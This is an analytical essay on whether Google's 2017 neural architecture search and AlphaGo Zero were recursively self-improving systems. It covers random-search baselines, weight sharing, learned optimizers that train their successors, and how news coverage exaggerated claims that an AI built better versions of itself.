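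People fixed the overall layout. It consists of runs of "normal" cells, which keep the image the same size, separated by "reduction" cells, which halve its height and width. All the normal cells share one design and all the reduction cells share another, though each copy learns its own weights. The controller designed both cells, and each cell consists of five blocks. For every block, the controller made five choices:

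- two inputs, from the outputs of the two previous cells or of earlier blocks
- an operation to apply to each input
- a way to combine the results, either adding them or placing them side by side

That makes 50 choices for the two cells together. The team picked the 13 available operations, mostly types of convolution and pooling, because they were common in published networks. White and colleagues put the number of possible designs at 10³⁵. The team also decided how many times to repeat the cells and how many filters to start with, and invented a training technique, ScheduledDropPath, that "significantly improves" the finished networks.

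The search ran for four days on 500 GPUs and trained 20,000 child networks for 20 epochs each. The team then fully trained the best 250 to pick a winner. On ImageNet, the largest NASNet got 82.7% of the test images right with its first guess, 1.2 percentage points above the best published human design. The paper concludes that NASNet beat all human designs, but its own table includes SENet, a hand-designed network that was unpublished at the time, at exactly 82.7%. NASNet needed 44% less calculation per image than SENet. Its advantage was clearer among networks small enough for a phone, where it scored 74.0% and the best hand-designed network scored 70.9%.

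The CIFAR-10 results depend on the training method. With cutout, which blanks out part of each training image, a large NASNet had an error rate of 2.40%, compared with 2.56% for Shake-Shake, a hand-designed network of similar size. Without cutout, Shake-Shake was slightly ahead, at 2.86% to NASNet's 2.97%.

A footnote in the NASNet paper understates the computing time of both the 2016 search and the new one by a factor of 24, because it labels GPU-days as GPU-hours. It gives the 2016 search as 800 GPUs for 28 days, "resulting in 22,400 GPU-hours", and the new one as 2,000 GPU-hours. But 800 × 28 is 22,400 GPU-*days*, or about 538,000 GPU-hours, and the NASNet search took 2,000 GPU-days, or 48,000 GPU-hours.

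White and colleagues say the 2016 search took two weeks rather than 28 days, which would halve the GPU time it used. Zoph and Le didn't report how long the search ran, only that a child network can take hours to train. Training 12,800 networks on 800 GPUs takes 16 batches, so each network would have had 42 hours in a 28-day run or 21 hours in a two-week run, and either is possible on 2016 hardware.

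### Was the controller any better than chance?

A good final network's accuracy could come from the controller, the menu of options that people wrote, or the way they trained the network. The simplest way to isolate the controller's contribution is to compare it with random search, which picks designs from the same menu by chance and keeps the best. Zoph and Le made this comparison on the Penn Treebank, and the controller's best cells were clearly better than those from random search.

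The NASNet team repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 and found a smaller gap. The best design from reinforcement learning beat the best random one by a little over one percentage point. They measured this after 20 epochs, before any of the networks had finished training, so the gap between finished networks could be different. The team concluded that random search could do reasonably well because their search space was so well constructed, and they named the design of that space as the paper's main contribution.

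Other researchers soon asked the same question about newer methods, which needed much less computation because they didn't train every child from scratch. ENAS, from 2018, kept the controller but trained one large network that contains every design in the search space. It tests a design by switching on the relevant part of the large network and using the weights already there, which is called weight sharing. DARTS, another weight-sharing method, has no controller. It starts with a blend of all the operations at every point, uses ordinary training to adjust how much each one contributes, and keeps the strongest.

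*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) gave random search a fairer test than earlier papers had. The ENAS paper had compared its method with a single random design, and the DARTS paper had used 8 for language and 24 for images. Li and Talwalkar tried over 300 for language and over 700 for images, using about as much computing time as DARTS. They saved time with early stopping, in which they trained many designs briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those four times as long, and repeated the process. In a second version, they combined random search with weight sharing.

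| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| Random designs, as tested by the DARTS team | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 2.89% (best run) |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76% |

Random search with weight sharing was the best of these on language and close to the best on images. The differences are also hard to distinguish from chance. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the language search with different random numbers, the result changed from 55.5 to 56.5, and six runs on images averaged 2.92%. They couldn't reproduce ENAS's 56.3 from the published code and design. Of 12 papers on new search methods at leading conferences since 2018, they found none that others could reproduce exactly.

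In their comparison, an LSTM with improved regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its training data, reached a perplexity of 57.3. The cell that the search found in 2016 had reached 62.4 with more than twice as many weights. The training methods differed, so this doesn't prove that the LSTM is the better cell, but better training of an old design had improved results more than the search had.

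In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) used an even simpler baseline. They ran each search method ten times and compared its choices with single designs drawn at random. On the Penn Treebank, the random designs had an average perplexity of 60.1, compared with 59.9 for ENAS, 60.6 for DARTS and 62.0 for a third method, NAO. On CIFAR-10, the same three methods beat the random designs, but by less than half a percentage point. In an early version of the paper, Yu and colleagues wrote that the random policy "outperforms" the search methods on average, and summaries such as the one by vitalab (2019) still include that claim. In the final version, they reported that the search methods and the random policy perform similarly.

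Such a result could mean either that nearly all the designs in the space are good or that the methods are bad at finding the better ones. Yu and colleagues tested this on a set of 423,624 small image networks whose true accuracy was already known. The best design in the set scored 95.06%, but the best that any of the three methods found in ten runs scored 93.33%, so the methods missed better designs.

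Weight sharing was the main reason ENAS rarely beat random search. Yu and colleagues ranked designs by their accuracy with shared weights and again by their accuracy after separate training. On a scale where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated, the agreement was 0.195 for the largest image networks and practically zero for the language ones. ENAS was therefore learning from scores that had little to do with how good a design was. When it was rewarded with the accuracies from separate training instead, its chance of beating random search on the same budget rose from 7% to 90%.

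Zoph and Le trained every child network separately, as did the NASNet team, so their controllers learned from scores much closer to each network's true performance. Short training makes those scores noisy, but it doesn't distort them the way sharing weights does. The poor results of weight-sharing methods are therefore weak evidence that the original methods were also no better than chance.

### A menu on which everything is good

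The limits of the search space affect both kinds of method. In *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) tested eight of the methods that need less computation on five image datasets. For each method and dataset, they trained eight designs chosen by the method and eight random ones from the same space, all with the same training recipe. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the chosen designs were worse on average than the random ones. The largest gain over the random designs on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 percentage points.

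Yang and colleagues then trained 214 random designs from the DARTS search space, which has the same general plan as NASNet's. The worst scored 96.18% and the best 97.56%, so even a perfect search could have gained only about half a point over the average of 97.03%. Retraining the same design with different random numbers changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average. They also replaced the set of operations with a deliberately poor one, and the average fell by only 0.18 points. They attributed the good results to the overall layout of the cell, which people had designed.

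Training had a much larger effect. The same eight random designs scored over three percentage points higher when trained with all the latest tricks than with a plain recipe. The best of the eight reached 98.15%, within a quarter of a point of the record at the time. Yang and colleagues concluded that most of the recent gains credited to architecture search had come from better training recipes.

None of these tests reran the searches of 2016 and 2017. Li and Talwalkar pointed out that Google hadn't released the search code, and that few others could have afforded to run it. The best evidence about NASNet's own search is still the NASNet team's comparison, which showed a gap of about one point before full training. The search made a real but modest contribution, which fits the later finding that people had already filled the search space with good options.

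Defenders of architecture search accept much of this but attribute it to the search spaces. White and colleagues note that the best of k randomly chosen designs should rank around the top 100/k per cent. With 20,000 designs, that is the top 0.005 per cent, which is excellent if a large share of the space is good. But if only one design in a billion works at all, 20,000 random picks have a 1 in 50,000 chance of including one, and a method that learns from partial successes has a great advantage. White and colleagues cite work in which random search did badly in large, varied spaces, but still recommend it as a baseline for every new method.

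The survey also reports that by 2022, automated searches had outdone the best hand-made designs on many tasks, including ImageNet. They were also useful where a network had to fit a limited amount of memory or respond within a set time. People find it tedious to adjust a network for every new phone, and a program can do it well without inventing anything. But the small search spaces full of good designs that make a search reliable also make a surprising discovery unlikely, because, as White and colleagues put it, adding too much knowledge of the field "introduces human bias".

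### What became of the method

Google originally used reinforcement learning to design neural networks, but in direct comparisons it performed worse than evolutionary search and Bayesian optimisation. Evolutionary search keeps a population of designs, makes small random changes to the good ones and discards the oldest. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to pick the next design to test. By the time of White and colleagues' survey, few researchers still used reinforcement learning to design networks.

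The bigger change was in computing time. Li and Talwalkar list NASNet's search at 2,000 GPU-days and the evolutionary search behind a rival network, AmoebaNet, at 3,150. DARTS took about five, and a single ENAS search took half a day on one GPU. Despite its faults, weight sharing made architecture search practical for university groups, and researchers published over 1,000 papers on the subject in the two years before the survey. Some later methods don't train the candidate networks at all. They pass a small batch of data through an untrained network and estimate its quality from the resulting numbers, an approach that *pTNAS* (2024) applies to networks for tables of data. Google Brain itself returned to random sampling for part of the search. In *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search*, Wen, Liu and colleagues trained a network to predict accuracy from a random sample of designs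 and found the combination "surprisingly effective".

Another group at Google made the search space far larger instead. In 2020, Esteban Real and colleagues presented AutoML-Zero, which searched for entire learning algorithms, including the rule for updating the weights. It built them from basic mathematical operations, such as adding and multiplying lists of numbers, rather than from ready-made layers. Starting from empty programs, an evolutionary search rediscovered small neural networks and the standard way to train them. White and colleagues cite this as one of the cases against random search, because almost every program in such a space is useless. AutoML-Zero removed most human designs from the search space, but it mostly found what people already knew, and it worked on very small problems.

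Meanwhile, people designed the most important architecture of the period, the transformer. A Google team published it in June 2017, a month before the NASNet paper, and it became the standard design for large language models. Transformers later spread to image recognition too, the field in which NASNet had become known. Researchers adapted architecture search to work within the transformer's human-designed layout. White and colleagues describe a search over versions of GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, in which the program chooses sizes: the number of layers, their widths, and the number of attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another).

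More recent searches use language models to propose the designs. *PhaseNAS* (2025) has the model build designs from a fixed list of components, while in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) a language model also writes the list. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* tests at most 160 designs in its search phases, whereas Zoph and Le's controller tested 12,800.

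## Did either system improve itself recursively?

Neither did. AlphaGo Zero was a fixed learner that got better at a game (level 1), and Google's architecture search was a fixed search for better learners (level 2). But both contained something like a loop, and five tests help show how far each loop went.

| Test | AlphaGo Zero | Architecture search |
|---|---|---|
| What changes? | The network's weights | The child networks' designs and the controller's weights |
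| Does the product become the improver? | Partly: it plays the next training games | No: a child network contributes only its score |
| Who sets the goal and the search space? | People | People |
| Do gains compound? | Within a run, until they level off | No: better child networks do nothing for the controller |
| How far does the skill reach? | One game | Several image and language tasks, but not designing networks |

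The second test determines whether a process is recursive, and the others help show how useful the recursion would be. For example, a compiler that compiles itself passes the second test, but its gains soon stop.

*Gödel Agent*, a 2024 paper about a program that rewrites its own code, has a compact way to describe what changes. In ordinary meta-learning (learning how to learn), each round follows the rule

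new policy = I(old policy, reward)

where a policy is a way of choosing actions and I is the algorithm that improves it. The policy changes every round and I stays the same. In a self-referential system, I changes too. AlphaGo Zero's policy is its network, and I consists of the tree search, the loss and the rule for updating weights. In architecture search, the policy is the controller and I is the REINFORCE rule. The child network, which is the product that everyone wanted, enters the formula only through the reward.

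Zoph and Le wrote that the controller would "learn to improve its search over time", and it did become a better designer. That makes it a level 1 learner whose task is design. Its skill also ended with the search. The NASNet team started their controller with small random weights, so it inherited nothing from the 2016 controller. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run also started from random play, even though an earlier three-day run had already produced a champion-level player.

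People set the goals and the options in both projects. Zoph and Le once reran their language search with two more functions available, maximum and sine, and got roughly comparable results. The controller could use these functions but had no way to create them. *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (2022) points out that automating one level of design often just creates work at the next, because once a program derives the learning algorithm, researchers have to design that program. A system could still improve itself recursively toward a goal set by people, but a fixed set of options would limit what it could achieve.

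Architecture search produced networks with wider uses than self-play did. When Zoph and colleagues built NASNet into a system for locating objects in photographs, it scored 43.1% on a standard measure, against 39.1% for the best earlier system. But only one of the early products of architecture search could have taken over the search itself. A network that recognises or locates objects could not, because it cannot output a list of design choices.

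### The cell that stayed out of the controller

That product was the recurrent cell from the 2016 language search. The controller is also a recurrent network, which Zoph and Le had built from standard LSTM cells in two layers of 35 units each. Their new cell had slightly outperformed the LSTM. With the same number of weights, it needed 1.228 bits per character to predict text, compared with the LSTM's 1.243, and it added half a point of BLEU, a common score for translation quality. Zoph and Le added the cell to TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, as NASCell so that other people could use it.

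When Barret Zoph and Quoc Le built their next controller, they didn't use the recurrent cell their search had found. The 2017 NASNet paper, which they wrote with two colleagues, describes a controller with one layer of 100 LSTM units. The team did improve the controller by replacing REINFORCE with a newer learning rule that was faster and more stable, but researchers had designed that rule by hand.

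A year later, *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018), which introduced ENAS, reported a recurrent cell with perplexity more than six points lower than the 2016 cell's. Zoph and Le were again co-authors, but the controller was still an LSTM with 100 units. No published search seems to have built its controller from a cell that an earlier search had found, although someone may have reported trying it in an appendix.

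None of the three papers gives a reason. The team had the code, the part and a place to put it, so the most likely explanation is that they saw little to gain.

### What would closing the loop have gained?

A better cell could have made the controller faster or wiser.

A faster controller would have barely shortened the search. The 2016 image search used up to 538,000 GPU-hours. Each child network processed 45,000 training images 50 times, for a total of 2.25 million passes through a network that could have millions of weights. The controller designed that network by making a few dozen choices, using about 20,000 weights in its LSTM layers, so it did well under a millionth of the arithmetic. Even if waiting and communication had raised its share of the GPU time to 1%, an infinitely fast controller would have saved only about 5,400 GPU-hours. Pham and colleagues identified the training of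 child networks as "the computational bottleneck".

A better controller could have saved more by finding an equally good design in fewer trials. Suppose, generously, that the new cell halved the number of trials. The search would then train 6,400 networks instead of 12,800 and use half the GPU-hours. The new cell would provide this saving only once, so each further saving would require another search to find a cell that improves the controller again. The table shows two ways this could go.

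| Round | Every cell halves the trials | Each percentage saving is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 12,800 | 12,800 |
| 1 | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 4,800 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 4,200 |
| 5 | 400 | about 3,800 |
| 13 | fewer than 2 | about 3,700 |

In the last column, successive rounds cut the number of trials by 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on, and the search never gets below about 3,700 trials. In the middle column, the percentage cut never shrinks, but after 13 rounds there are almost no trials left to cut, because a search has to train at least one network. Either way, the loop shortens the search without improving the best design in the search space. The team could use the trials this frees up to explore a larger search space, but a person would have to define it.

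There is also no reason to expect the second halving. The 2016 search rewarded cells for predicting the next word in English text, and a cell can be good at that without being good at choosing filter sizes. To select directly for better controllers, the search would have to base each candidate cell's reward on a complete architecture search run with that cell. Running an image search for each of the 15,000 cells in the language search would mean training 192 million networks. The search would need a substitute measure that takes less compute, and it would be limited by how well that measure identified better controllers.

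By contrast, Pham and colleagues thought about the bottleneck and devised weight sharing, which, despite its faults, cut the GPU-hours more than a thousandfold. That equals about ten halvings in one step, and they did it without using anything an earlier search had produced.

### A loop that researchers did close

A few years later, another group at Google Brain used learned optimizers to train their own successors. An optimizer is the rule that turns measured errors into weight updates, and the usual choice is Adam, which people designed. A learned optimizer is a small neural network that does the same job. It has weights of its own that must be trained, and another learned optimizer could train them.

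*Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2020) describes an optimizer that was trained on about 6,000 small tasks and then used to train new optimizers from scratch. It did this about as well as Adam with hand-tuned settings, though the results got worse if training continued past 10,000 steps. The process was recursive, since a learned optimizer trained other learned optimizers, but it brought no improvement over Adam, which was designed by hand.

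In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (2021), Metz, Freeman and colleagues started with ten optimizers with random weights and had them train one another, without any hand-designed optimizer. Roughly every three hours, the software compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one's weights, along with the optimizer that had been training it. At first they learned slowly or failed. After some days they were about as good as Adam with one fixed setting, which sped up their training of one another. By the end of ten days on 500,000 processor cores, they outperformed Adam even when it had a setting tuned for each task. The team was right to call this a "positive feedback loop", because the optimizers that came out of one round did the training in the next, and the experiment therefore counts as level 3.

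It is also a narrow case, because people chose the tasks, the optimizers' layout and the rule for picking winners, and the final comparison used the same kind of tasks the optimizers had trained on. The paper doesn't compare the loop with the same ten days of training with Adam, so it is hard to say how much the feedback contributed.

A much stronger optimizer then failed at the same job. *VeLO* (2022) describes an optimizer that needed fewer steps than Adam with a tuned learning rate on most of 83 ordinary tasks, with a median speed-up of more than three times. The researchers set it to retrain a copy of its own design on a cluster of about 4,000 machines. The error fell at first, but training went out of control after about 500 steps. VeLO did train an older and simpler learned optimizer, which kept improving for the three days of the run. The researchers thought that training an optimizer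 was too unlike the tasks VeLO had learned from, and concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach". They didn't have the resources to study the failure carefully, so it may have had a simple fix. Still, it is a small example of how Chalmers's proportionality thesis can fail, because VeLO's large advantage over Adam at training most networks didn't make it better at training its successor.

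### AlphaGo Zero's feedback was real

AlphaGo Zero has a stronger claim to being recursive than its place at level 1 suggests, and a stronger claim than architecture search. Its improved network played the next training games and guided the search that corrected its own moves. Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaGo "becomes its own teacher". In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Google DeepMind researcher Schaul (2024) defines self-improvement as a process in which a system gets better and its outputs affect what it learns from later, and gives self-play as a prototypical example.

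The search improves on the network's first guesses, and this improvement seems to have grown during training. At the start, the network had random weights and gave the search no useful guesses, so the complete program must have been nearly as weak as the network alone. By the end of the 40-day run, the search was adding 2,130 Elo points. In that sense the improver itself got better, because the improved network was part of it.

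AlphaGo Zero's feedback loop improved its training data but not its training method. Similarly, a human player who reviews each day's games with the same checklist may improve for years, because better games provide better material to review, but the checklist itself does not improve. In AlphaGo Zero, the equivalents of the checklist were the search algorithm, the loss function and the network architecture, and only people improved those.

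Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's method as a version of policy iteration, which dates back to at least 1960 and alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Each round starts from the policy that the previous round improved. The formula from *Gödel Agent* allows for this, since the old policy is one of the inputs to I. If such feedback were enough for recursive self-improvement, the term would cover a textbook algorithm that predates Good's essay, along with most of reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero's loop justifies calling the program self-improving, but it doesn't show that the program was improving its way of learning, which the argument for an intelligence explosion requires.

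### Is it a matter of degree?

Researchers in meta-learning object more broadly that a sharp line between recursive and ordinary improvement is artificial. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on the subject since the 1980s, developed systems that cross that line in steps. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), his 1987 framework used evolution to improve both solutions and the procedures that generate them, and a 1994 system altered parts of its own learning strategy as it ran. The Gödel machine of 2003 is a design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for improvements, once it has proved that the change will help. *MetaGPT* (2023) dates the first concrete implementations of recursive self-improvement to 1987, whereas in 2015 Yampolskiy knew of none that qualified.

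Schaul places self-modifying systems on a spectrum by how much of themselves they can change and inspect. No system reaches the far end, because the hardware, the computer's basic operations and ultimately the laws of physics stay fixed. This is a good argument against any definition that requires a system to change everything about itself. Schaul also argues that making a fixed part changeable can only raise the limit on what a system could achieve, because the system could always restore that part's old value, except that it might learn worse when more of its parts can change.

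That exception matters in practice because the spectrum measures how much a system *can* change, which is a poor guide to how much it improves. The Gödel machine is near the far end of the spectrum, but Schaul says past designs for self-referential systems were not practical or even meant to be. The difference between being able to change and improving also helps explain the disagreement about 1987. *MetaGPT* counts systems that have the right structure, while Yampolskiy wanted software that keeps improving its ability to improve.

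So the objection succeeds against a simple yes or no, and on a scale of this kind both 2017 systems rank above zero but near the bottom. AlphaGo Zero could change its weights. The architecture search could change its controller's weights and the layout of other networks, but never the controller's own layout. Someone who prefers degrees can still check which parts of the improving process the product has taken over, and in architecture search it has taken over none.

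The word "recursive" adds to the confusion. Schaul calls self-improvement recursive when a system's outputs are the same kind of thing as its inputs and are fed back to it, as when a language model learns from text it has written. This can happen even if the system's learning method never changes, so a paper that reports recursive self-improvement in Schaul's sense may be describing level 1.

### Loops with people in them

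Finally, a level 2 search can be one part of a level 3 process that people run. The NASNet paper provides some evidence of this. Zoph and colleagues wrote that the design of their search space "took much inspiration" from the LSTM and from the cell that the 2016 search had found. They also estimated that the new search was about seven times as efficient as the old one. A product of the first search therefore helped shape the second, through the people who had studied it.

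It is unclear how much the first search's cell helped the second search. The same paper also credits several image networks that people had designed, and most of the speed-up came from the decision to search for a small cell instead of a whole network. If inspiring a later search is enough to make something part of the loop, then those hand-designed networks were part of it too, and so is any published result that gives its readers an idea. Under the wider definition of recursive self-improvement, which covers a whole research operation, the cell would have to increase the group's capacity for further research. Running the second search with and without the cell would measure that, but nobody made this comparison for the search space, and the controller never received the cell.

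## What did companies and the press say in 2017?

In their announcements, neither Google nor DeepMind described its system as recursively self-improving, but they used phrases that come close, such as "neural nets to design neural nets" and a program that becomes "its own teacher". Journalists and bloggers then shortened and embellished these phrases, and a few described an AI that copies itself or rewrites its own code.

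### January to May: software that makes software

An early article on architecture search, MIT Technology Review's *AI Software Learns to Make AI Software* (18 January 2017), carefully distinguished the two results of Zoph and Le's first search. The software's design beat published results on a language test, while its designs for images "rivaled the best designed by humans". Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher who had explored the idea in the 1990s, found the work exciting but said that it still needed too much computing power to replace experts.

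Other sites retold this article and changed some of its details. ITPro's *AI software learns to self-replicate* kept the point about computing power, but its headline didn't match the experiment, in which the software designed a different kind of network from itself. FinTech Futures' *Google’s AI software beats humans at writing AI software* presented the result of a single language test as a general superiority over human programmers. BrainStation's *When Artificial Intelligence Learns to Build AI* reported that the software had "outperformed human-made designs", a claim that applied to the language test, but then quoted Zoph and Le claiming only that their image network "rivals" the best human one.

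Google presented the work to a much larger audience on 17 May at Google I/O, its annual developer conference. In an accompanying blog post, *Making AI work for everyone*, chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote that AutoML showed "it's possible for neural nets to design neural nets". He hoped that within three to five years, hundreds of thousands of developers would be able to do what only a few PhDs could do then. On stage, he asked the audience to think of the candidate networks as "little baby neural nets", according to ScienceAlert (2017). Futurism (2017) reported his remark that the team had joked about achieving "AI inception", a reference to the film about dreams within dreams.

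The word "child" came from the researchers. Le and Zoph (2017) used it in *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture* for the models that the controller proposes. They described the models' designs as "on par" with those of experts on both tests, a more modest claim than in their research paper, which reported a record on the language test.

A second magazine article from the same day, MIT Technology Review's *Why Google’s CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence*, contains most of what a reader needed to judge the announcement. The experiments had occupied 800 graphics processors for several weeks, which few companies could afford. Le and Zoph laughed when the magazine asked whether they were about to put themselves out of a job. According to the article, easier machine learning also suited Google's plans to sell cloud computing, where it trailed Amazon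 and Microsoft. Those plans help explain why Pichai talked about developers and the shortage of experts rather than machines improving themselves.

ScienceAlert summarised AutoML as "teaching AI to teach itself" and expected that future systems could be "partly self-built". Futurism mistook the language task for speech recognition, but its article ended by predicting that advances by people would lead to advances by machines, "which lead to better tools for humans, and so on". This was closer to a real loop than most of what followed, although the loop included human researchers and there was no evidence yet that AutoML had produced it.

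### October: a student and a teacher

AutoML returned to the news on 16 October, a few days before DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. The Next Web's *Google’s AI can create better machine-learning code than the researchers* (2017) described a robot student that had become "the self-replicating master" and machines "capable of replicating their own programming". The writer reassured readers that the singularity was not near, but explained the singularity as "self-aware machines". Recursive self-improvement doesn't require self-awareness, so the reassurance did not correct the claim about self-replication. Slate's summary, *Google created machine-learning software that can program machine-learning software* (2017), was more restrained and added that AutoML could handle only "relatively basic A.I. tasks".

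On 20 October 2017, the trade site MediaPost linked to a Futurism story under the headline *Google Machine Learning Software Learns To Replicate Itself*. ScienceAlert republished what appears to be the same story, and its text is a reasonable summary that never mentions replication. It describes AutoML as AI designed to help Google "create other AIs" and notes that adapting an existing system is still easier than designing a network from scratch.

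In DeepMind's announcement on 18 October, Silver and Hassabis wrote that each round of training produced "a new, stronger version of AlphaGo Zero", and that the technique was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Both statements are defensible if they refer to playing Go. But a new version of a piece of software usually has changed code, whereas each version of AlphaGo Zero differed from the last in its weights. The program used no human games, but its search method and network design drew on plenty of human knowledge.

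The headlines emphasised AlphaGo Zero's independence. Inquirer ran Agence France-Presse's report as *Self-taught, ‘superhuman’ AI now even smarter* (2017), and South China Morning Post ran the Guardian's as *‘It’s able to create knowledge itself’*. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017) had the most misleading headline but one of the best explanations. "Learning to learn" is another name for meta-learning, but AlphaGo Zero's learning method stayed the same. The article correctly described the feedback loop, in which the program stores what its search found and uses it to improve the estimates that guide the next search. It also said that the method mainly suits problems where one wants the best of an enormous number of possibilities. Yet its opening paragraph said that the breakthrough "removes a primary limit on how smart machines can become".

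Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who had lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in May, came closer than anyone else prominent to using the language of the old argument. He wrote on the social network Weibo that "humans seem redundant in front of its self-improvement", as translated by Guo (2017) in *New version of AlphaGo can master Weiqi without human help*. This was fair as a Go player's remark about Go, since the program had improved by playing itself and had not needed human games. Out of context, it sounds like a claim that AI no longer needs its designers.

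Other experts were more cautious. Hassabis told the BBC that "we're obviously a long way from full AI", a remark that Fortune repeated on 19 October. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI versus AI* that it would be a mistake to believe "we've learned something general about thinking". He said the approach would not work on less structured problems, such as robotics or understanding language, where situations are more complex and there is no clear measure of success.

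A short Netimperative article combined the two systems. Its first sentence matches The Next Web's headline about AutoML almost word for word, but the article then continued with AlphaGo Zero as though it were the same news. It ended by explaining that "machines teaching machines" is a key part of the singularity. Neither system would have supported this on its own, but together they could be mistaken for one machine that taught itself and designed other machines. AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play a game but designed no machines, and AutoML designed other networks but didn't use them to improve itself.

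### The making of the AI "child"

Google announced NASNet's results on 2 November. In *AutoML for large scale image classification and object detection*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) reported that NASNet's accuracy on ImageNet was 1.2 percentage points above all previous published results and "on par with the best unpublished result", which belonged to the hand-designed SENet. They also explained that people had redesigned the search space because the original method would have taken many months on such a large dataset.

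The story that made NASNet famous came from Futurism, and ScienceAlert republished it by 3 December. According to the story, AutoML had created a "child" that "outperformed all of its human-made counterparts". The text still mentioned "previously published results" when it gave the 1.2% figure, but it no longer mentioned the tie with SENet. Slashdot's *Google's AI Built an AI that Outperforms Any Made By Humans* shows ScienceAlert's headline, which did not mention images. The World Economic Forum's copy, *This Google AI created a ‘child’ AI to help it solve problems*, includes a summary in which NASNet "vastly outperforms" the best existing models and a photograph of a humanoid robot in a Turkish factory.

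Some later versions changed the claim. On 12 December, the blogger Cabe Atwell wrote in element14's *Google's AutoML AI is better* that AutoML uses reinforcement learning "to build superior versions of itself". The news site Anti-Media went furthest. Its *Google's Artificial Intelligence Built Its Own AI* (2018), which another blog reposted in May 2018, called the project "an early example of recursively self-improving AI" and AutoML a "seed AI". That term comes from the intelligence-explosion literature and means a first program that can improve itself until it far exceeds what its designers built.

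| Source | Wording | What had disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and colleagues, research paper | Best accuracy "among the published works", level with the best unpublished network | – |
| Zoph and colleagues, Google post | Above published results, "on par with the best unpublished result" | Nothing |
| ScienceAlert, text | "outperformed all of its human-made counterparts" | The tie with SENet |
| Slashdot, quoting ScienceAlert's headline | "Outperforms Any Made By Humans" | The restriction to image tasks |
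| World Economic Forum, summary | "vastly outperforms" | The small size of the lead |
| element14 | "superior versions of itself" | The difference between controller and child |
| Antimedia | "recursively self-improving AI" | The human-made search that stayed fixed |

The research paper wasn't entirely consistent either. The table uses the revised version from April 2018, whose abstract includes the careful phrase "among the published works". But the next sentence describes NASNet, without that qualification, as 1.2% better than "the best human-invented architectures". A reporter who relied on that sentence would have left out the tie through no fault of their own.

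Several of the articles in the table are undated, but a shared mistake shows which ones are related. They do not form a single chain in which each writer copied the one above. Google reported that NASNet had helped an object-detection system score 43.1%, "4% better" than the previous best. Futurism changed this to "4 percent more efficient". The same error appears in Alphr's *Google's AI builds its own AI child* and in *Onward to the Singularity*, an editorial by Raevenlord on the hardware site TechPowerUp, so both probably drew on Futurism, directly or through a copy. Alphr also misreported Google's comparison of a small NASNet with other models for mobile platforms, writing that NASNet "outperforms mobile platforms by 3.1%".

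The Independent and element14 both quoted Google's two posts directly and avoided the mistake about efficiency. Both also mentioned academic competitions, and element14 may have used the Independent as a source. The misreading therefore arose in more than one chain of copied articles. The Independent wrote that the original AI had "trained its creation" to outperform every similar human-built system. That AI, the controller, only proposed designs, and ordinary training set the weights of each network.

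Futurism made a related mistake when it wrote that AutoML tested NASNet and used the results "to improve its child AI", thousands of times over. The search trained 20,000 different networks and fed their results back to the controller. The team built NASNet afterwards from the best cell. Google's parent-and-child metaphor may have encouraged the error, because parents raise the same child for years, whereas the search kept very few of its networks. Futurism also said that NASNet recognised objects in live video, although Google had tested it on still photographs.

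The metaphor does less to explain the word "itself", which Google's posts don't use for AutoML's designs. The word more likely came from the habit of calling everything AI. Google had separate names for the controller and the child. A writer who calls both of them "an AI" ends up with "an AI that builds AI", which is a fair description but is easily shortened to an AI that builds itself. Raevenlord went further and told readers that AutoML "has been increasingly put to work in improving its own code". Neither Google's NASNet post nor the research paper describes AutoML doing this.

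### Three claims and the papers

The claim that the AI outperformed any made by humans was nearly true of published image networks but false in general. NASNet only equalled the unpublished SENet, and it was tested only on images. People also designed part of the system. Zoph and colleagues "manually predetermined" the overall layout, and for the object-location result they plugged NASNet into Faster R-CNN, a detection system that people had designed.

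Anti-Media went further, reporting that Google's researchers said AutoML is better than humans at creating AIs. The researchers had compared finished networks, not their designers. A person can design a good network after trying a few dozen ideas, while the search needed thousands of trials on hundreds of processors. Comparing people and AutoML as designers would require giving both the same budget and the same range of tasks.

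The claim that Google's system built better versions of itself matters most for the intelligence-explosion argument, but it has the least support in anything Google published. The system's controller designed NASNet, and NASNet could not design networks. The controller did become a better designer during the search. "Self-replicating" was even less accurate, because the search would have had to produce another controller, along with the software that builds and tests the networks it designs.

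People confused the computing power needed to run a finished program with the amount needed to create it when they claimed that both systems needed less. Scientific American wrote that "AlphaGo Zero's training involved four TPUs". In the same article, Etzioni called it remarkable that DeepMind could train the system in 40 days on four TPUs. AlphaGo Zero used four TPUs to play a match, but training took far more.

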